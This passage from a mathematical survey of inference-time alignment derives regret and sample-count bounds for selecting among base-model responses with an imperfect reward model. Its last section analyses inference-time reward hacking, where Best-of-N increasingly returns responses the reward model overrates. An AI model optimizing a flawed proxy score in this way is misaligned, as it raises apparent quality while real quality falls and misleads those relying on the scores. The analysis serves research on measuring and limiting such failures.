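The bound does not depend on the number of samples $N$. For $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.05$ it is 0.125, half the value in the example, because a proof that covers every base model requires a smaller constant. Halving the bound requires either halving the reward model's error or quartering $C$. On a right-or-wrong task, where $C$ is one divided by the base model's probability of being right, quartering $C$ means making the base model right four times as often.

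The proof imagines an adversary who knows the method and picks the true reward to make it fail.

1. The adversary sets the reward model to zero on every response. The samples and scores now carry no information about the true reward, so the method's output distribution $\hat\pi$ is the same whatever the true reward is. The adversary can therefore work out $\hat\pi$ first and choose the true reward and the comparator $\pi^*$ afterwards.

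2. For a given comparator, let
$$D = \sum_y \frac{(\pi^*(y) - \hat\pi(y))^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad r^*(y) = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}}{\sqrt{D}} \cdot \frac{\pi^*(y) - \hat\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$
The true reward is positive on responses that the comparator gives more often than the method does, and negative on those it gives less often.

3. The mean of $r^*(y)^2$ under the base model is $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, so the reward model has exactly the permitted error. The regret is $\sum_y (\pi^*(y) - \hat\pi(y))\, r^*(y) = \varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{D}$. It remains to find a comparator for which $D$ is at least $C/16$.

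4. Let $\hat C$ be the coverage coefficient of the method's own output. If $\hat C > C/8$, the adversary uses the base model itself as the comparator. Expanding the square gives $D = \hat C - 1 > C/8 - 1$, which is at least $C/16$ because $C \ge 16$.

5. If $\hat C \le C/8$, the adversary mixes the base model with the distribution $\pi_{\max}$ whose coefficient is $C_{\max}$:
$$\pi^* = \lambda\, \pi_{\max} + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \lambda^2 = \frac{C}{2C_{\max}}.$$
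The coefficient of this comparator is $C/2 + 1 - \lambda^2$, which lies between $C/2$ and $C$. Expanding the square and using $2ab \le \tfrac12 a^2 + 2b^2$ on the cross term shows that $D$ is at least half the comparator's coefficient minus $\hat C$. This is at least $C/4 - C/8 = C/8$.

A method can incur regret by straying from the base model, since the responses it returns more often may be worse than average (step 4), or by staying close to it, since it may miss good ones (step 5). A rule that picks one of $N$ samples returns any given response at most $N$ times as often as the base model does, so $\hat C \le N$. With fewer than $C/8$ samples, only step 5 can apply.

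The bound depends on the adversary choosing the comparator after the method is fixed. If the method knew the comparator in advance, it could use rejection sampling to imitate that comparator and, with enough samples, achieve regret close to zero however bad the reward model was. The bound therefore limits methods that must do well against every comparator with coverage up to $C$.

### Keeping the true reward within its range

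The framework assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, but the formula in step 2 can give values outside this range. Negative values are easy to fix, because adding the same constant to $\hat r$ and $r^*$ changes neither the error nor the regret. The largest reward is harder to keep within the range. In step 5, $\pi_{\max}$ puts all its probability on the base model's rarest response, and the formula gives that response a true reward of roughly $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{C_{\max}}$.

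The construction can require true rewards that do not fit on a scale from 0 to 1, as the boiling-point example shows. The rarest response, D, has base-model probability 0.01, so $C_{\max} = 100$. If every score is zero and ties are broken at random, Best-of-N returns a sample from the base model. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.05$, the construction gives D a true reward of 0.4975 and the other responses $-0.005$, and the regret is 0.35. These rewards fit on the scale after a small shift. With $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.118$, the error of the original example, D would need a true reward of 1.17, which does not fit. For a real language model, the excess can be far larger. If the rarest response has 500 tokens, each with probability one half, its true reward would have to be about $10^{75}$ times $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, even when $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is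 small.

The published proof therefore does not establish the bound for limited rewards. The argument with a good or bad set does, under two conditions. Some set of responses must have total probability $1/C$ under the base model, with $C \ge 2$, and the hidden error $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ must be at most $R_{\max}/2$. Setting every score to $R_{\max}/2$ then keeps all true rewards within range and forces a regret of at least

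$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}.$$

The condition on the set is easy to meet when responses are long, because a language model typically spreads its probability over so many responses that some set of them has a total probability very close to any required value.

The condition on the error is necessary because regret can never exceed $R_{\max}$, while $\sqrt{C}$ grows without limit. When $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is above $R_{\max}/2$, the adversary can use a more probable set, with probability $(2\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/R_{\max})^2$, and force a regret of $R_{\max}/4$. For $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.05$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, this version of the floor rises with $\sqrt{C}$ until $C = 100$, then stays at 0.25. Huang and colleagues call the range where $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} \le R_{\max}$ non-trivial.

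### A worst case, not a forecast

The bound describes what an adversary could do, so nobody can insert a measured error and coverage coefficient and read off the regret to expect. The proof relies on a reward model that cannot tell any two responses apart. For a more informative reward model, the construction in step 2 gives a regret of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}\sqrt{D} + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r].$$

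A method that favors high-scoring responses can make the difference between the last two terms negative. If the scores separate good responses from bad ones by a wide enough margin, this difference cancels the first term.

Huang and colleagues give an example of such a margin. They plotted the scores that four reward models gave to correct and incorrect answers to one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Under the best of the four models, the highest-scoring correct answer scored above every incorrect one. Best-of-N with a large $N$ would therefore pick a correct answer on that problem. They conclude that their assumptions may sometimes be too pessimistic.

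The lower bound on regret, like the change-of-measure bounds in the previous section, depends on how one measures error. With mean absolute error, for example, the error on a set with probability $1/C$ can be $C$ times the average, so the lower bound on regret grows in proportion to $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$.

Part of the mean squared error can be harmless, as when a reward model rates every response 0.2 too high. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes this part by subtracting each prompt's average score before measuring the error, and shows that the centered error is enough to bound regret. But centering does not weaken Proposition 2.3, because the errors in step 2 already average to zero under the base model.

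Centering the reward model's scores does not remove errors of scale, such as doubling every score. These errors do not change the number of misordered pairs, but Sriraman and Block prove that a low rate of misordered pairs does not guarantee low regret in expected reward. Under this weaker requirement on the reward model, success therefore has to be defined differently, for example by their win rate.

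### The same bound in offline reinforcement learning

The square root of coverage appeared in reinforcement learning before anyone applied it to selecting responses. In offline reinforcement learning, a learner must choose actions using only a fixed dataset that another policy collected. In inference-time alignment, an action corresponds to a response, and the policy that collected the data corresponds to the base model.

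Many early guarantees required the dataset to cover every policy that the learner might choose, a condition called all-policy concentrability. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, needed coverage only of the optimal policy, or of whichever policy the learner is to match. They measured it by the largest density ratio, which is $C_\infty$. Their simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, where the learner picks one of several actions with noisy rewards. There the policy to match always takes the same action, so $C = C_\infty$. With $n$ data points and $C \ge 2$, they proved that the best achievable regret is of order

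$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Statistical errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so this is again an error multiplied by $\sqrt{C}$.

A pessimistic rule achieves this level of regret. It subtracts a margin of error from each action's average reward in the data, using a wider margin for actions with less data, and picks the action with the highest result. Without the margin, the rule can fail, because an action that appears only once may have a high average by luck.

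When $C < 2$, the regret shrinks exponentially in $n$. The optimal action then makes up more than half of the data, so a learner can usually find it by choosing the most common action. The same holds for selecting responses. If the comparator always gives one answer and the base model gives that answer more than half the time, a learner can usually find it without a reward model by returning the most common answer.

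A lower bound is more informative if it holds at many levels of coverage. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) criticizes earlier results for fixing a single level of difficulty, which leaves open how regret grows as problems get harder. Its own bounds cover a range of levels, as do those of Rashidinejad and colleagues. Proposition 2.3 holds for every $C \geq 16$, which is why it can show that regret must grow with $\sqrt{C}$.

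### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) extends these ideas to training on human comparisons. It proves that fitting a reward function by maximum likelihood and then maximizing it can fail, while a pessimistic version is near-optimal under a coverage assumption.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) extended the pessimistic approach to general classes of language models in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They asked whether reward hacking happens because the data lack the necessary information or because algorithms use the data badly. Their example has four responses and $n$ comparisons between samples from the base model.

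| Response | Base-model probability | Reward if $r_1$ is true | Reward if $r_2$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a_3$ | the rest | 0 | 0 |

For large $n$, the probability that no comparison includes $a_1$ or $a_2$ is about 13%. In that case, no algorithm can distinguish $r_1$ from $r_2$ using the data, so none can reliably match a comparator that always gives the better of the two rare responses. That comparator has a coverage coefficient of $2n$, so this regret is due to missing information. A comparator that always gives $a_0$ has a coefficient of only 2, and an algorithm should be able to match it.

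Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used training method that penalizes KL divergence from the base model, does not achieve this. If the penalty is weak, DPO can put most of its probability on the wrong rare response, and its regret against $a_0$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. If the penalty is strong, the trained model generally stays too close to the base model. The algorithm causes this regret. When Huang, Zhan and colleagues added a chi-squared penalty, a one-line change to DPO, the regret against $a_0$ fell to order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

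Their general guarantee for this method, called $\chi$PO, uses the same coefficient $C$ as Proposition 2.3. Suppose that the set $\Pi$ of candidate models includes the ideal model under the new penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. That factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is much better than another it wins almost every comparison, so the outcomes reveal little about how large the gap is. The guarantee also requires a penalty strength suited to $C$. A default strength that ignores $C$ gives a bound proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$.

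Much of this also applies at inference time. Huang and colleagues use the same change of measure and chi-squared penalty to obtain a selection rule whose regret matches the bound in Proposition 2.3 up to a constant. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) presents two algorithms that match that bound while also limiting what the responses reveal about the reward model's training data.

The training-time bound shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, because more comparisons make the trained reward model more accurate. The inference-time bound does not depend on $n$ in this way, because the reward model is fixed and drawing more responses does not correct it. The assumption about candidate models is no longer needed, since nothing is being trained. The guarantees also apply to each prompt rather than to an average over prompts. This makes them harder to apply, because a reward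 model with a small average error can still have a large $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ on a particular prompt.

### When preferences do not fit a single reward

The $\sqrt{C}$ rate assumes that a true reward exists. But a group of people may prefer one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and no numerical reward can represent such a cycle. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. The preference model's error $\varepsilon$ is its root mean squared error over pairs of base-model responses. The paper measures failure by the duality gap, which is zero only if no other distribution of responses would be preferred to the method's more than half the time.

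For a base model that gives each of $K$ responses with equal probability, they prove that any method can be forced to have a gap of at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon K}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is at most $\sqrt{2}/(3K)$. The largest coverage coefficient of any distribution here is $C_{\max} = K$, so the floor grows in proportion to coverage itself. The reason is that errors now attach to pairs. Two responses with probability $1/C$ each come up together with probability of order $1/C^2$, and so rare a pair can hide an error of order $C\varepsilon$. The proof again uses two situations that the method cannot tell apart, one in which the apparent favorite really is best and one in which a rival narrowly beats it.

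The coverage requirement is also stricter because any distribution can serve as the opponent, so the bound involves $C_{\max}$ instead of the coverage of one chosen comparator. Huang, Zhan and colleagues had already proved that, for training with general preferences, no guarantee can depend on a single comparator's coverage alone.

Hosseini and colleagues give two algorithms that match their lower bound up to a constant. The simpler one has a gap of at most $3\varepsilon C_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is one over the probability of the rarest response. This guarantee is uninformative for long responses, because the gap can never exceed 1 and $C_{\max}$ is $2^{500}$ for the 500-token response above.

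## How many samples does any selection rule need?

The regret floor in the previous section comes from errors in the reward model, so exact scores would remove it. But even with exact scores, a selection rule can return only responses the base model has produced, so it still needs a minimum number of samples.

### A cap on density ratios

Suppose a rule draws $N$ responses independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and returns one of them. Let $A$ be any set of responses. The rule can return a response from $A$ only if at least one draw lands in $A$. Each draw does so with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$, so the chance that at least one does is at most $N$ times as large. If $\hat\pi$ is the distribution of the returned response, then

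$$\hat\pi(A) \le N \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(A).$$

In particular, no rule can return a response more than $N$ times as often as the base model does. In the boiling-point example, best-of-4 returns the worst answer almost four times as often as the base model does.

The comparator has no such limit, so it may be out of reach. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set. To bound it from below, let $A$ be the set of responses whose density ratio $w(y)$ exceeds $N$. Then

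$$\text{TV}(\pi^*, \hat\pi) \ge \pi^*(A) - \hat\pi(A) \ge \pi^*(A) - N \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(A) = E_N.$$

Returning one of $N$ draws therefore imposes exactly the cap that defines the excess-mass divergence $E_N$.

Block and Polyanskiy proved this bound for arbitrary distributions in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023). Huang and colleagues adapted it to language models. Their lemma is correct, but its proof counts $E_N$ twice, and the extra factor of two reappears in one of their regret theorems.

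Suppose only one response is good, the base model gives it with probability 1/1000, and the comparator always gives it. Then $E_N = 1 - N/1000$, while the chance that $N$ draws miss the good response is exactly $0.999^N$.

| Draws $N$ | Lower bound $E_N$ | Chance of missing the good response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.905 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.606 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.050 |

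With 500 draws, a rule finds the good response 39% of the time, and it needs about 3,000 draws to find it 95% of the time. The lower bound reaches zero at 1,000 draws because adding up the $N$ probabilities double-counts cases where several draws give the same good response. The resulting error is only logarithmic, since reducing the chance of a miss to $\delta$ requires about $1000 \log(1/\delta)$ draws.

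### Rejection sampling comes close to the limit

Block and Polyanskiy asked how closely a rule could imitate $\pi^*$ if it knew both distributions exactly. They showed that rejection sampling, which John von Neumann published in 1951, is close to the best possible method. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. Choose a cap $M$ on the density ratio.
2. Go through the $N$ draws in order, accepting draw $y_i$ with probability $\min\{w(y_i)/M,\, 1\}$.
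3. Return the first accepted draw. If there is none, return a fresh draw from the base model.

Each draw has a probability of $(1-E_M)/M$ of acceptance. An accepted response follows the comparator's distribution with its density ratio capped at $M$ and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. This capped distribution is within $E_M$ of the comparator. The chance of accepting nothing in $N$ draws is at most $\exp(-N(1-E_M)/M)$, so

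$$\text{TV}(\pi^*, \hat\pi) \le E_M + \exp\left(-\frac{N(1-E_M)}{M}\right).$$

A larger cap distorts the comparator less but makes acceptance rarer. If $M$ is large enough that $E_M \le \varepsilon/2$, then $N = 2M\log(2/\varepsilon)$ draws reduce the distance to $\varepsilon$. The lower bound requires $E_N \le \varepsilon$, so the upper and lower bounds usually differ by little more than a logarithmic factor.

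In the geometric example, the comparator has an average density ratio of 7.7 and a largest ratio of about a million. $E_N$ stays between $0.22/N$ and $0.25/N$ until $N$ reaches about 700,000. After 100 draws, every rule is still at least 0.0024 away from the comparator. To come within 0.01, a rule needs at least 24 draws, and rejection sampling with $M = 47$ succeeds with 250. A calculation based on $C_\infty$ would have given an estimate of several million.

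#### Guarantees from a single number

If we know only the coverage coefficient $C$, we can use the inequality $E_M \le C/M$ and set $M = 2C/\varepsilon$, which requires on the order of $(C/\varepsilon)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws. Block and Polyanskiy show that, apart from the logarithm, no better guarantee is possible from $C$ alone. Their example has a rare set of responses that the base model gives with probability $\varepsilon/N$ and the comparator with probability $2\varepsilon$. With $N$ draws, no rule can return a response from this set with probability above $\varepsilon$, so every rule falls short of the comparator by at least $\varepsilon$. The coverage coefficient is at most $1 + 4\varepsilon N$, so some comparators with coefficient $C$ require about $C/(4\varepsilon)$ draws.

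This example changes with $N$, and no single comparator can be equally hard to imitate at every $N$, because the area under a comparator's $E_M$ curve from $M = 1$ upward is at most $(C-1)/2$, while a curve proportional to $1/M$ has infinite area. The geometric comparator stays close to such a curve up to about $M = 10^6$, but the coverage coefficient this requires grows with the logarithm of that range. Block and Polyanskiy prove a general result of this kind, in which one fixed pair of distributions is almost as hard as possible for all large $N$.

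A bound on KL divergence is much less useful here, as it was for the tail measure. Block and Polyanskiy's lower bound implies that some comparators with a KL divergence of at most 1 require more than $10^{21}$ draws to come within 0.01. A bound on total variation distance guarantees nothing, because the comparator may give responses that the base model never gives.

### From distance to regret

A rule can differ from the comparator without losing any reward, for example when all responses are equally good. Distance becomes regret when the reward depends on the responses that the rule cannot return often enough. Suppose the true reward is $R_{\max}$ for every response whose density ratio exceeds $N$, and zero for all others. The derivation of the distance bound then gives

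$$\text{Regret} \ge R_{\max} \cdot E_N.$$

For any base model, comparator and $N$, there is therefore a true reward on which every selection rule has at least this much regret, even if $\hat r = r^*$. This is at least as strong as the bound $\tfrac12\text{Cov}_{2N}$ from Chen and colleagues. Capping the ratio at $N$ removes at least half the probability of any response whose ratio is $2N$ or more, so $E_N \ge \tfrac12\text{Cov}_{2N}$.

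With exact scores, Best-of-N nearly matches this limit without access to the comparator. It returns the best response in any batch of draws, so it does at least as well as a rejection sampler choosing from the same batch. The distance bound for rejection sampling, multiplied by $R_{\max}$, therefore also bounds the regret of Best-of-N.

### Right-or-wrong tasks need about $C$ samples

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for a task with one right response, which has a true reward of 1 and a base-model probability of $1/C$. All other responses have a reward of zero. The reward model scores the right response too low by $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ (or by 1, if that is smaller) and makes no other errors. As long as $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is below 1, it therefore still ranks the right response first. The first part of their Theorem F.3 states that any rule with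 $N < C/2$ has regret above

$$\min\{2\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}},\, 1\}.$$

Because of the extra factor of two, the theorem requires regret above 1 when $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is at least one half, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. A direct count gives a correct and simpler result. With fewer than $C/2$ draws, the chance of drawing the right response is below one half, so the regret is above one half. This bound does not depend on the reward model's error, and it is much stronger than the published bound when that error is small. For example, when $C = 1000$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.001$, the published bound is 0.063.

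Sriraman and Block prove a similar result for win rate, the probability of beating a fresh response from the base model, with ties counted as half. Their Proposition 1 concerns a comparator with $E_M = 0$ and a perfect reward model. For any $M \ge 2$ and any target $\delta < 1/2$, there is an example in which every method needs at least order $M$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to reduce its win-rate regret to $\delta$. They call this a computational bound because Best-of-N would easily achieve a small regret with exact scores and unlimited samples.

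A right-or-wrong task again shows why. Suppose the base model is right with probability $1/M$ and the comparator is always right. Against a wrong opponent, a right response wins and a wrong one ties. Against a right opponent, a right response ties and a wrong one loses. Being right is thus worth half a win in either case, so a rule's win-rate regret is half its chance of returning a wrong response, which is at least

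$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^N.$$

For $M = 1000$, reducing the regret to 0.05 takes about 2,300 draws.

This result depends on the frequent ties between wrong responses. If no two responses ever tied, the $N$ draws and the opponent's response would each be equally likely to be the best of the $N+1$. With exact scores, Best-of-N would then win with probability $N/(N+1)$, so its regret could not exceed $1/(N+1)$. It would need only 19 draws to reach a regret of 0.05, however poor the coverage.

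### A more accurate reward model calls for more samples

The number of samples a method needs to reach the lowest possible regret depends on the reward model's error. This minimum regret, measured in expected reward, is of order $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. To get close to it, a method must also reduce the regret from missing good responses to that order. A more accurate reward model lowers the minimum, so reaching it takes more samples.

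Theorem 4.2 of Huang and colleagues gives a lower bound on regret for rewards between 0 and 1. For any $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} \le 1/4$ and any number of samples $N$ up to order $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, there is an example with reward-model error at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ in which every selection rule has regret of at least order $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors. The coverage coefficient in the example is only logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

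The proof uses a shorter version of the geometric example, with the cutoff $I$ at about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$. If every response with a ratio above $N$ has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the regret is at least $E_N$, or roughly $0.22/N$. Huang and colleagues use rewards near one half for the rare responses, which gives a smaller constant. For $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.001$, the cutoff is 10, $C$ is about 4.3, and $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is about 0.0021. No rule can guarantee a regret that low with fewer than 120 draws. Halving the reward model's error roughly doubles this number.

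### How the requirement depends on both quantities

The best known guarantee is for the rule from Huang and colleagues that matches the regret floor up to a constant. The number of samples it uses is of order

$$\frac{R_{\max}\sqrt{C}}{\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The lower bounds above do not match this. One requires order $C$ samples, and the other requires order $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ when $C$ is small. For $C = 10{,}000$, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}} = 0.001$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the guarantee calls for about 100,000 samples, before constants and logarithms. The lower bounds would leave room for a rule that needed only $C + 1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$, or 11,000.

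Huang and colleagues claim only that the dependence on $1/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is necessary. But Block and Polyanskiy's example with a rare set also shows that the factor $\sqrt{C}$ is necessary, once we place the reward on that set:

1. Let the comparator give responses from the rare set with probability $p$, and let the base model do so with probability $p/(2N)$. Outside the set, the comparator's probabilities are proportional to the base model's. The true reward is $R_{\max}$ in the set and zero elsewhere, and the reward model is exact.
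2. The coverage coefficient satisfies $C - 1 \le p^2 \div \frac{p}{2N} = 2Np$, so $p \ge (C-1)/(2N)$.
3. With $N$ draws, a rule returns a response from the set with probability at most $p/2$. Its regret is therefore at least
$$\frac{R_{\max}\,p}{2} \ge \frac{R_{\max}(C-1)}{4N}.$$

When $C$ is large, this is at most $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ only if the number of draws is at least about $\tfrac14 R_{\max}\sqrt{C}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$. A suitable $p$ exists whenever $C \le 2N$. For smaller $N$, the right-or-wrong task already forces a regret above $R_{\max}/2$.

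In the numerical case, a selection rule needs about 25,000 draws, so the hoped-for 11,000 is not enough. The comparator produces a response from the rare set 20% of the time, and the base model does so four times in a million. With 25,000 draws, a rule can return a response from the set at most 10% of the time, so its regret is at least 0.1, which equals $\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$.

The worst-case joint dependence on $C$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ is therefore known up to logarithmic factors. Many tasks with the same $C$ need fewer draws. On a right-or-wrong task with $C = 10{,}000$ and exact scores, reducing the regret to 0.1 takes about 23,000 draws, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 46,000. In the rare-set example, the same tenfold reduction in regret raises the number of draws needed from 25,000 to 250,000.

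### Better information and early stopping

All of these lower bounds assume only that the selection rule returns one of $N$ independent draws from the base model. They hold however the rule chooses among the draws, even if a human expert or an exact proof checker makes the choice.

The bounds also apply to rules that stop early. If a rule examines draws one at a time and stops when it finds an acceptable one, the number of draws $T$ is random. By Wald's identity, the expected number of draws that land in a set $A$ is $\mathbb{E}[T]\cdot\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$. The chance of returning a response from $A$ cannot exceed this expected number, so the cap on density ratios holds for each prompt with $\mathbb{E}[T]$ in place of $N$. The rule can still make fewer draws on easy prompts than on hard ones.

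### Revising answers and changing the prompt

The bounds do not directly apply to methods that generate a new response from earlier drafts, because the final response need not be one of the original samples. However, the new response is usually another sample from the same language model, with the drafts and perhaps some criticism of them added to the prompt. The longer prompt changes the distribution over responses and therefore the coverage.

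The counting argument still works if we apply it to each call separately. The chance that a method returns a response from $A$ is at most the sum of each call's average probability of producing one. Revision therefore helps only if the drafts make good responses more likely. If including them in the prompt raises the probability of the good response from 1/1000 to 1/50, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 150 further draws instead of 3,000. The sampling theorems cannot predict whether this will happen, because it depends on how well the model can use its own drafts.

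The same reasoning applies to rewriting the prompt, adding worked examples or supplying a reference document. Each of these replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a different distribution, and the lower bounds then apply with the new distribution's coverage coefficient. If a method tries several prompts, its sample count must also include the draws from prompts that don't help.

### Training the model

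Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, training may not avoid the problem of poor coverage, even though it changes the model's probabilities directly. Their learner has more freedom than a selection rule because it can query the true reward (possibly with noise) of responses it has sampled, and can sample from updated models as well as the base model. The goal is a model with high true reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model.

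They study a simple family of models called linear softmax models. Each response has a list of $d$ numerical features $\phi(y)$, and a parameter vector $\theta$ adjusts the base model's probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \exp\left(\frac{\langle \theta, \phi(y)\rangle}{\beta}\right).$$

This includes language models in which training changes only the last layer. The learner does not know a response's features until it samples that response.

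Their Theorem 2.1 concerns problems in which the best model under this objective has a uniform coverage coefficient of at most $C_\infty$. With rewards on a scale of width 1, any learner that succeeds on all such problems must do one of two things. It must query the true reward at least $|\mathcal{Y}|/8$ times, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses, or it must draw a number of samples of at least order

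$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_\infty\right\}.$$

The first option is infeasible for long responses. The second comes from an example with only one good response. An updated model gives that response a reasonable probability only if $\theta$ points in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can either search through directions, which takes exponentially many samples when there are many features, or sample from the base model until the good response appears, which takes about $C_\infty$ draws.

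The exponential terms limit the lower bound that the theorem proves. For $\beta = 0.05$ and $d = 8{,}000$, both terms are about 22,000, so the theorem cannot prove that a learner needs more samples than that, even if $C_\infty$ is in the millions. With fewer features, the limit is lower. The term $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ is less restrictive than it looks, because the KL penalty already keeps $C_\infty$ below $e^{1/\beta}$.

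#### Feedback can be cheap when samples are not

Coverage limits the number of samples but not the number of reward queries. This distinction matters when feedback comes from people or from slow software tests. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of reward queries does not depend on coverage. It has two phases:

1. It samples many pairs of responses from the base model, but it asks for their rewards only if the difference between their features lies in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. With $d$ features, it soon runs out of new directions.
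2. It repeatedly fits a linear reward model to the feedback, uses rejection sampling to draw a response that this model favors, and asks for that response's true reward. In directions with too little feedback from the first phase, it ignores the fitted reward. This keeps the density ratios to roughly $C_\infty$ in most cases, so that rejection sampling remains affordable.

The total number of samples scales as $C_\infty$ times a polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$ and the inverse of the target regret. Even after training, the system needs up to order $C_\infty$ draws from the base model to generate each response, ignoring logarithmic factors, because it uses rejection sampling.

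Ordinary training would store the improvement in the model's parameters, so generating later responses would take little compute. But Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can both run in polynomial time and use little feedback if it explores using only linear softmax models and outputs such a model.

The hard example behind Theorem 2.1 has only one prompt, so the learner has no easier prompts to learn from. Developers train on many prompts, and skills learned on easy ones may make good responses to hard ones more likely. The theorem does not cover how much this helps. If a developer then selects among samples from the trained model, that model replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the lower bounds, and its coverage determines how many samples are necessary.

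### Building a response step by step

A method that intervenes while the model is generating a response can need far less sampling than one that waits for complete responses. In the earlier 500-token example, the comparator picks the first of two tokens 60% of the time and the base model picks it half the time. The largest density ratio over complete responses is $1.2^{500}$, so rejection sampling on complete responses would need that many tries on average to reproduce the comparator exactly, which is infeasible. Rejection sampling one token at a time also reproduces the comparator exactly, but it needs an average of only 1.2 tries per token, or 600 token draws in total.

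The token-by-token method requires the comparator's probability for each next token. In a real task, finding these probabilities requires knowing how good the finished response is likely to be after each possible continuation, which is much harder to judge than a complete answer. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner can learn this efficiently under the extra assumption that a next-token model of the same linear kind can represent the best model. Their algorithm explores at each step instead of over whole responses, so the computation it needs depends on coverage per token rather than per response.

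## Why can Best-of-N get worse as N grows?

A rule cannot return a good response before drawing one, so the lower bounds on sampling all favor a large $N$. But each extra draw is also another chance to find a response that the reward model badly overrates. In the boiling-point example, the expected true reward of Best-of-N is

$$J = 0.99^N - 0.4 \cdot 0.9^N - 0.2 \cdot 0.6^N,$$

which rises and then falls.

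| $N$ | Expected true reward | Expected reward-model score | Probability of returning D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The true reward peaks at $N = 15$. From $N = 67$ onward, Best-of-N does worse than a single draw from the base model, yet the expected score keeps rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the top score among many candidates tends to belong to a response that the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues also measured such declines on math problems.

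### An upper bound with two terms

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues bounds the regret of Best-of-N against any comparator with coverage coefficient $C$. Once $N$ is at least of order $C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_{\text{RM}})$, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{R_{\max} \cdot C}{N} + \sqrt{N} \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{RM}},$$

with a logarithmic factor on the first term. That term is the cost of not finding responses as good as the comparator's, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second term is the cost of trusting the reward model's errors, and it grows.

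The proof compares Best-of-N with an imaginary rule that knows the comparator. This rule is the rejection sampler from the previous section, with a cap of $M$ on the density ratio, and it examines the same $N$ draws as Best-of-N. If it accepts none of them, let it return the last one, so that it too always picks from the batch. Write $\pi_R$ for the distribution of its response, $\hat\pi$ for that of Best-of-N, and $\hat J$ for the expected reward-model score. The regret is then the sum of four differences:

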